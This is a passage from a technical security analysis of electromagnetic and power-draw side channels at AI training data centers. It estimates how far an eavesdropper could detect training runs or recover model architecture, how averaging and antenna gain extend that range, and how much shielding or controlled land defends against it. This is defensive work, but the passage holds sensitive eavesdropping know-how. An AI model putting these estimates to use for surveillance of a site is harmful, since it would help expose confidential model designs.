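The electrical load shows when a run starts, pauses, crashes and ends. The size of the swings in load gives a rough count of the accelerators taking part, and the interval between swings gives the length of a step. Someone who also knows which chips the site uses could combine this information with the length of the run to estimate its total computation.

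Estimates of a training job's size based on dips in power draw can be badly wrong. Many training programs overlap calculation with communication, which makes the dips shallower and the job look smaller. Two jobs running at one site produce a mixed pattern. At the grid connection, a drop in computing work can also look the same as a switch to backup power.

Architecture is much harder to recover from the load. The part of ModelSpy that takes in the whole signal used 500 values a second, but changes faster than about 20 a second barely get through the power supplies. A very large model's layers might run almost slowly enough to follow. If a 5-second training step passes forward and backward through 100 layers one at a time, each pass through a layer takes about 25 milliseconds, which is only slightly too fast. But real training usually splits the work into smaller pieces and runs many layers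 at once, which would blur the pattern.

Model weights can't be stolen this way. With a bandwidth of 20 Hz and a very good SNR of 60 dB, Shannon's formula gives at most about 400 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than 600 years to transmit, and nearly all of the bits would describe timing rather than weights. The formula alone doesn't rule out recovering a cryptographic key, which is only a few hundred bits long. But a chip handling a key draws a few watts among many megawatts, and its power draw changes far too quickly for the power supplies to pass the changes on.

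### Smoothing the load

Power swings can damage generators, so grid operators want them reduced. A site can store energy and release it during the high-power phase, or give the accelerators extra work during the dips. Both measures also hide some of the information in the swings.

Smoothing the load does not require much storage. If the power draw of 100,000 GPUs drops by 66.7 MW for one second in every five-second step, holding the load constant means storing and releasing about 53 megajoules per step, or roughly 530 joules per GPU. Wear is the harder problem, because the storage would go through more than 17,000 charge cycles a day. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the service life of the smoothing features built into some newer Nvidia racks at only one to two years. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads an 80% power drop that happens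 within milliseconds over tens of seconds.

Extra work is quicker to deploy but wastes electricity. In the same example, filling the dips completely would raise the GPUs' energy use by about a fifth. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs matrix multiplications whenever activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5%. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), similar software drawing up to 800 watts completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's measured power. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine a power cap, energy storage and extra work.

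Sites that run several jobs can also stagger when the jobs start. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that delays waiting jobs by a few seconds so that one job's power peaks coincide with another's dips. This makes the individual jobs harder to tell apart, but it doesn't help a site that uses all its machines for one run.

A data center can meet a utility's limits on power swings without hiding the pattern in them. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, allows variations of up to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The main component of the swing from 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of about 25 MW, so a reduction of only 8 dB could satisfy the rule. An eavesdropper could then average the remaining signal over many steps. At 0.4 Hz, a day contains about 35,000 steps, which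 would give up to 45 dB of processing gain if the steps were perfectly regular.

Smoothing also leaves the start and end of a run visible. Minimum power levels and slow ramps obscure the exact times, but the average load still rises by tens of megawatts for weeks. To hide that rise, the owner would have to keep the machines busy between runs, either with other useful jobs or by wasting power.

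## From range to controlled distance: a worked estimate

Each wire and pipe that leaves the site needs its own check, but for radio signals an owner can draw one line around the hall. This section estimates where that line might fall for a hypothetical hall, 100 m long and 50 m wide, in which 10,000 accelerators all work on a single training run. The estimate uses one published measurement and several assumptions, and it depends more on the assumptions.

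### The inputs

The measurement is 6 m, the distance at which Xiao and colleagues' ModelSpy system could still recover a model's architecture from one consumer graphics card. They measured from the outside of the computer's case, so the figure already includes the case's effect on the signal. Most of the other inputs are signal gains or losses, in decibels, relative to that experiment.

| Input | Value | Status |
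|---|---|---|
| Range for one accelerator | 6 m | Measured on a consumer card, unknown for server accelerators |
| Antenna gain beyond ModelSpy's | +20 dB | Assumed |
| Loss in the hall's walls | −15 dB | Assumed |
| 10,000 machines in lockstep | +40 dB | Calculated, never measured |
| Averaging over many training steps | 0 dB | Unknown |
| Receiver and background noise | Same as in ModelSpy's tests | Assumed |
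| Weakening with distance | Free space (n = 1) | Assumed |
| Added shielding | None or 60 dB | The owner's choice |

An antenna's gain grows with its area, so getting 20 dB more than ModelSpy's 20 cm panel takes a dish about ten times as wide, or 2 m across. That is too big for a backpack, but an eavesdropper could keep it in a rented warehouse. The wall loss is slightly less than the 17 dB that the ITU's model gives for the lowest tenth of cases in thermally efficient buildings at 5 GHz. The 40 dB is for machines that all start each operation at the same moment.

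### From 11 m to 1.1 km

In free space, a total change of Δ decibels gives a range of

d = 6 m · 10^(Δ/20)

| Case | Δ | Interception range |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator behind the wall | 20 − 15 = 5 dB | 11 m |
| 10,000 accelerators in lockstep | 5 + 40 = 45 dB | 1.1 km |
| The same hall with 60 dB of shielding | 45 − 60 = −15 dB | 1 m |

Most sites already control 11 m of ground, but very few control 1.1 km. The 11 m figure doesn't account for masking, so it is cautious for a hall where the neighboring machines do unrelated work. At 1 m, an eavesdropper would have to be almost touching the shield.

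The 1.1 km range applies only to the pattern that all the machines share. That pattern may include the sequence of layers if the machines are closely synchronized, but it does not include the weights. The experiment that narrowed down individual weights worked from 1 m, and the same 5 dB would extend that to less than 2 m, even with no other machines nearby.

The interference limits allow much longer ranges. Kuhn calculates that a Class B device emitting wideband pulses at the limit has a free-space range of roughly 30 km. Most data center hardware is Class A, which may emit 10 dB more, but the wall assumed here also absorbs 10 dB more than Kuhn's, so one machine in this hall has the same range. The curve of the Earth would block the direct path at about 26 km if the source and the antenna were both 10 m above the ground. For a steady clock line in a 1 MHz band, the same assumptions give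 only 110 m. Knowing that a machine complies with the limit therefore leaves its range uncertain by a factor of almost 300.

### Which inputs matter most

The lockstep range of 1.1 km assumes free-space scaling. With n = 1.65, the exponent for offices, it falls to about 400 m. This second calculation leaves out the 15 dB of wall loss because the office exponent already includes walls.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

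| Input | Values tried | Lockstep range |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from a server accelerator, relative to a consumer card | −20 to +20 dB | 110 m to 11 km |
| Gain from lockstep | 0 to 40 dB | 11 m to 1.1 km |
| Wall loss | 32 to 6 dB | 150 m to 3 km |
| Extra antenna gain | 10 to 30 dB | 340 m to 3.4 km |
| Averaging | 0 to 20 dB | 1.1 to 11 km |
| Weakening with distance | n = 1.65 to 1 | 400 m to 1.1 km |
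| Better receiver | 0 to 8 dB | 1.1 to 2.7 km |

The source strength and the lockstep gain are the most important and least certain numbers in the estimate. Each spans 40 dB, and nobody has published a measurement of either for a server accelerator. In a hall that splits the model into 16 pipeline groups, the lockstep gain would be 28 dB and the range about 270 m.

The gain from averaging is the hardest input to bound. A day contains about 17,000 five-second training steps. Adding their energy without aligning the waves would give a gain of about 21 dB, and aligning them perfectly would give 42 dB. The 20 dB in the table is therefore a moderate guess, and a patient eavesdropper might do better if the steps are regular enough.

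Some of the favorable assumptions also conflict. At 5 GHz, a 2 m dish has a beam about 2 degrees wide, which covers only 14 m of the building's front from 400 m away. The dish would miss most of the 10,000 machines and lose much of the lockstep gain, which reduces the range from 1.1 km to about 400 m. An antenna with the same area but a different shape could cover the whole front, so 1.1 km is still the better figure for planning.

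### Turning a range into a boundary

The owner has to decide which secret to protect before turning these ranges into a boundary. Protecting only the weights takes a few meters of controlled distance, while hiding the architecture during training means planning for the 1.1 km case. Distance alone cannot hide that a large run is under way, because the site's power draw also reveals it.

The controlled distance depends as much on the adversary as on the secret. The U.S. Air Force manual tells its security officers to imagine managing one trained spy with three to five years of experience and expensive but standard equipment. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of published research. The manual's spy might be able to use the 2 m dish. The larger operation could also build special receivers, practice on identical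 servers and average signals for months.

The owner then has to choose an acceptable probability of being wrong. The antenna and the averaging depend on the adversary, so the owner should fix them at the worst case for the chosen adversary. The source strength and wall loss are facts about the site that the owner does not yet know. Suppose that the source is uncertain by 20 dB either way and the walls by about 13 dB, and that each of these is two standard deviations. The combined standard deviation is

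√(10² + 6.5²) ≈ 12 dB

To keep the chance of underestimating the signal at 5%, the owner needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 20 dB. This moves the boundary from 1.1 km to 11 km, farther than any data center owner controls. If measurements reduced both uncertainties to 5 dB either way, the margin would be about 6 dB and the boundary about 2 km.

### What counts as controlled ground

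The US government calls the area inside such a boundary inspectable space. The December 2025 version of the US military's Traditional Security Checklist defines it as the three-dimensional space around the equipment "within which TEMPEST exploitation is not considered practical". Space also counts if someone has and exercises the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper there. The 2001 Air Force manual required only that the authority exist. Under the newer wording, a fenced field that nobody patrols may not qualify.

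In the manual, inspectable space is the area where the risk of discovery would deter an adversary, so it can include exposed ground outside the fence where a person with an antenna would stand out. Foreign bases count only where American personnel can get in with less than an hour's notice. A neighbor's warehouse would usually fail a similar test for a private company, because the company has no right to search it. The company also can't remove a van from a public road.

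The controlled space is three-dimensional, so a tenant upstairs can be inside the horizontal boundary and still be uncontrolled. Drones and neighboring high-rises pose the same problem.

### Trading land for shielding

In free space, 20 dB of shielding reduces the range tenfold and the area of the circle a hundredfold. For the lockstep hall, the first 20 dB shrinks the circle from about 360 hectares to 3.6. The next 20 dB removes only another 3.5 hectares, so the first layer of shielding saves far more land than any later one.

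The hundredfold rule treats the hall as a point, but the table measures the controlled distance from the walls of the 100 by 50 m hall and includes the hall in the area. The shielding is in addition to the 15 dB from the walls. The last column assumes that a survey confirms the original estimates.

| Controlled distance | Land | Shielding without a survey | Shielding after a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
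| 1 km | 345 ha | 21 dB | 7 dB |
| 300 m | 38 ha | 31 dB | 17 dB |
| 100 m | 6.6 ha | 41 dB | 27 dB |
| 30 m | 1.7 ha | 51 dB | 37 dB |
| 10 m | 0.8 ha | 61 dB | 47 dB |

When the boundary is close to the hall, the building takes up most of the enclosed land. Moving the boundary from 100 m to 10 m saves less than 6 hectares and requires another 20 dB of shielding. An owner in open country would probably buy the land, while an owner in a city may have to shield. The figures for 10 m are likely to be somewhat high, because an eavesdropper that close is near only a few of the machines and the rest contribute less than the estimate assumes.

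Land and shielding also fail differently. A guard can see a hole in a fence but won't notice a worn seal on a shielded door. However, land doesn't protect against a contractor or another tenant who is already allowed inside the boundary.

During the Second World War, the US Army had to choose between shielding a cipher machine and controlling the area around it. According to a declassified history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Bell Labs had to practically encapsulate the machine to contain its signals. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and blocked access to the controls, and the Signal Corps turned it down. Instead, the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. That zone extended only about 50 feet from its center, although Bell's engineers had already read a cipher center's traffic from 80 feet away.

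### Replacing assumptions with a survey

A survey should start with the source, which is the largest uncertainty an owner can remove. Running the alternating-workload test on one closed rack would replace the 6 m figure from a consumer card with one for the site's own hardware. The survey should then measure the wall loss and the noise at the fence. The lockstep test has to wait until the hall is in service.

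The Air Force manual describes two kinds of test, suited to different stages. In a zone test, one team measures how much the building weakens signals, and a laboratory measures how far the equipment's emanations reach. The two results have to match. Testing a building takes a team of three a day to a day and a half, and testing a personal computer in the laboratory takes one or two days. An AI hall would take longer, but an owner could use this approach before the racks arrive. In a facility test, the team looks for compromising emanations beyond the inspectable space while the real equipment runs. This test covers the combined effect of the source, the walls and the many machines running together.

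A facility test that finds nothing is useful only if it is more sensitive than the eavesdropper's equipment. Suppose that testers at the fence trigger their recordings from the machine and average a million repetitions, for a processing gain of 60 dB. If they see nothing above the noise, the signal in a single repetition is at least 60 dB below the noise. An eavesdropper with a 20 dB better antenna and 30 dB of processing gain would then be at least 10 dB short of detecting the signal. Without the averaging, finding nothing would be very little evidence that this eavesdropper would fail.

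Under the manual, test results take precedence over all other guidance, but a facility test remains valid only while the equipment and its arrangement stay the same. The manual also requires recertification at least every three years. AI companies replace hardware more often than that, and a software change that synchronizes the machines more closely could lengthen the range even if the hardware stays the same. An owner should repeat the source and lockstep measurements after each major upgrade. The wall measurements should stay valid longer if nobody cuts new openings.

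The manual's rules of thumb differ enough to make measurements worthwhile. It lists a nominal 20 dB of attenuation for 6 inches of reinforced concrete and, a few lines later, about 12 dB for an 8-inch reinforced concrete wall. An owner who picked the wrong figure would misjudge the free-space range by a factor of 2.5.

### What current documents require

The Air Force manual comes closest to stating a distance for a whole site. It sorts buildings by their inspectable space (less than 20 m, 20 to 100 m, or more than 100 m) and sorts equipment on a similar scale by how far its emanations reach. The single accelerator, with a range of 11 m, would fall into the middle equipment class, which covers 1 to 20 m. The lockstep hall would exceed the scale, because the manual was written for offices with computers and its table for choosing countermeasures stops at equipment with a range of 100 m.

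The 2025 checklist gives distances only for separating equipment. It requires 1 m between machines that handle secret information and lines that lead to a radio transmitter, and 30 cm between such machines and unprotected lines that leave the inspectable space directly. A government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority can require more and can define the inspectable space. A private AI company has no such official unless it works on a government contract.

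The SL5 Standard, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, has the most detailed requirements for AI sites. Any system with network access to protected models must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and those windows must have radio shielding and not open. Equipment in the zone may use only wired connections. Builders should include radio shielding and power conditioning in the original construction as far as practicable. Racks for systems that handle the most capable models' weights must also meet the NSA's shielding specification.

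Version 0.1 gives no controlled distance. It mentions fences, controlled areas and site selection as layers of security, but leaves open the TEMPEST class of the Red Zones, the attenuation of the racks, and whether the weight systems need a separate rack, room or building. A site with 300 m of controlled ground needs about 30 dB less shielding than one with 10 m, so the task force can't sensibly set the attenuation without also setting a distance or a range of distances.

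The draft lets a company's chief security officer certify the facility, but acknowledges doubts about whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A published distance and test method would help, because an outsider could then check the result.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers the computing environment and was open for comment until September 25, 2026. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a related initiative, so stating a distance is outside its scope. A rule on emanations would fit naturally in that initiative.

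The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis of February 2026 examined how widely used standards, including NIST's main catalog of security controls and ISO/IEC 27001, apply to sites that train frontier models for a single owner. Its executive summary lists emanations among the gaps but gives no distance. The summary's near-term recommendations cover saved copies of models, management networks, firmware and incident response, but not emanations. The foundation suggests adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards, and these could include a site survey.

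The Congressional Research Service memorandum that Wyden and Brown attached to their letter describes past government practice as a safe zone of "many hundreds of feet" and says that antennas could pick up emanations from as far as a mile away under good conditions. These figures are in the same range as the lockstep estimate only by coincidence, since they come from general accounts of TEMPEST that do not concern accelerators. No current document appears to derive a controlled distance for an AI hall.

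### Whether heavy shielding is worth the money

The main argument against spending much on any of this is that, according to the memorandum, ordinary cyberattacks work so well that attackers have no need to collect emanations "except in the most unique circumstances". An employee with access could also copy a terabyte of weights onto a fast drive in about 20 minutes, while receiving the same amount over even an ideal 50 MHz radio channel at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB would take at least 129 days.

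This argument is right for most AI companies today. Suppose a shielded hall costs an extra $20 million and protects secrets worth $1 billion. The shielding pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least two percentage points. A company whose engineers can download the weights to a laptop would almost certainly lower that chance more by spending the money on access controls.

The argument weakens as a company closes the easier routes. Thiergart and colleagues want the most sensitive systems cut off from outside networks, with two authorized people present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone. They also want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. A radio signal bypasses that limit. The same ideal channel at −20 dB could carry 0.72 Mbit/s, so an owner who capped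 the outgoing link below that rate could in theory lose data faster through the walls than through the network. This comparison exaggerates the danger for weights, but it is a reasonable way to decide how much leakage to accept.

Intelligence services may also choose passive listening even if it is more expensive than other methods. According to the memorandum, a foreign service might prefer it because it leaves no malware or login records for investigators to find. It also suits secrets that are small and lose their value once the owner knows they have been stolen, such as a cryptographic key or the design of an unreleased model.

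Some spending is better done early. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they can't retrofit it at short notice. A company can tighten its access controls in months, but it would struggle to add metal shielding to a working hall or buy neighboring land after someone has built on it.

These estimates do not call for 100 dB of shielding around the whole hall. With 100 m of controlled ground, the imagined hall needs 27 to 41 dB beyond what its walls already provide, depending on whether the owner has done a survey. A well-sealed metal building with a loss of 32 dB, the ITU's median for thermally efficient buildings at 5 GHz, would supply 17 dB of that. If the owner also allows for the 20 dB a patient adversary could gain by averaging, the total rises to 47 to 61 dB. The Air Force's standard for shielded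 rooms and buildings falls in this range, at 50 dB plus 10 dB for wear. The manual calls such shielding very expensive and requires a specific justification for it. The stricter NSA specification makes more sense for a few racks that hold keys or weights.
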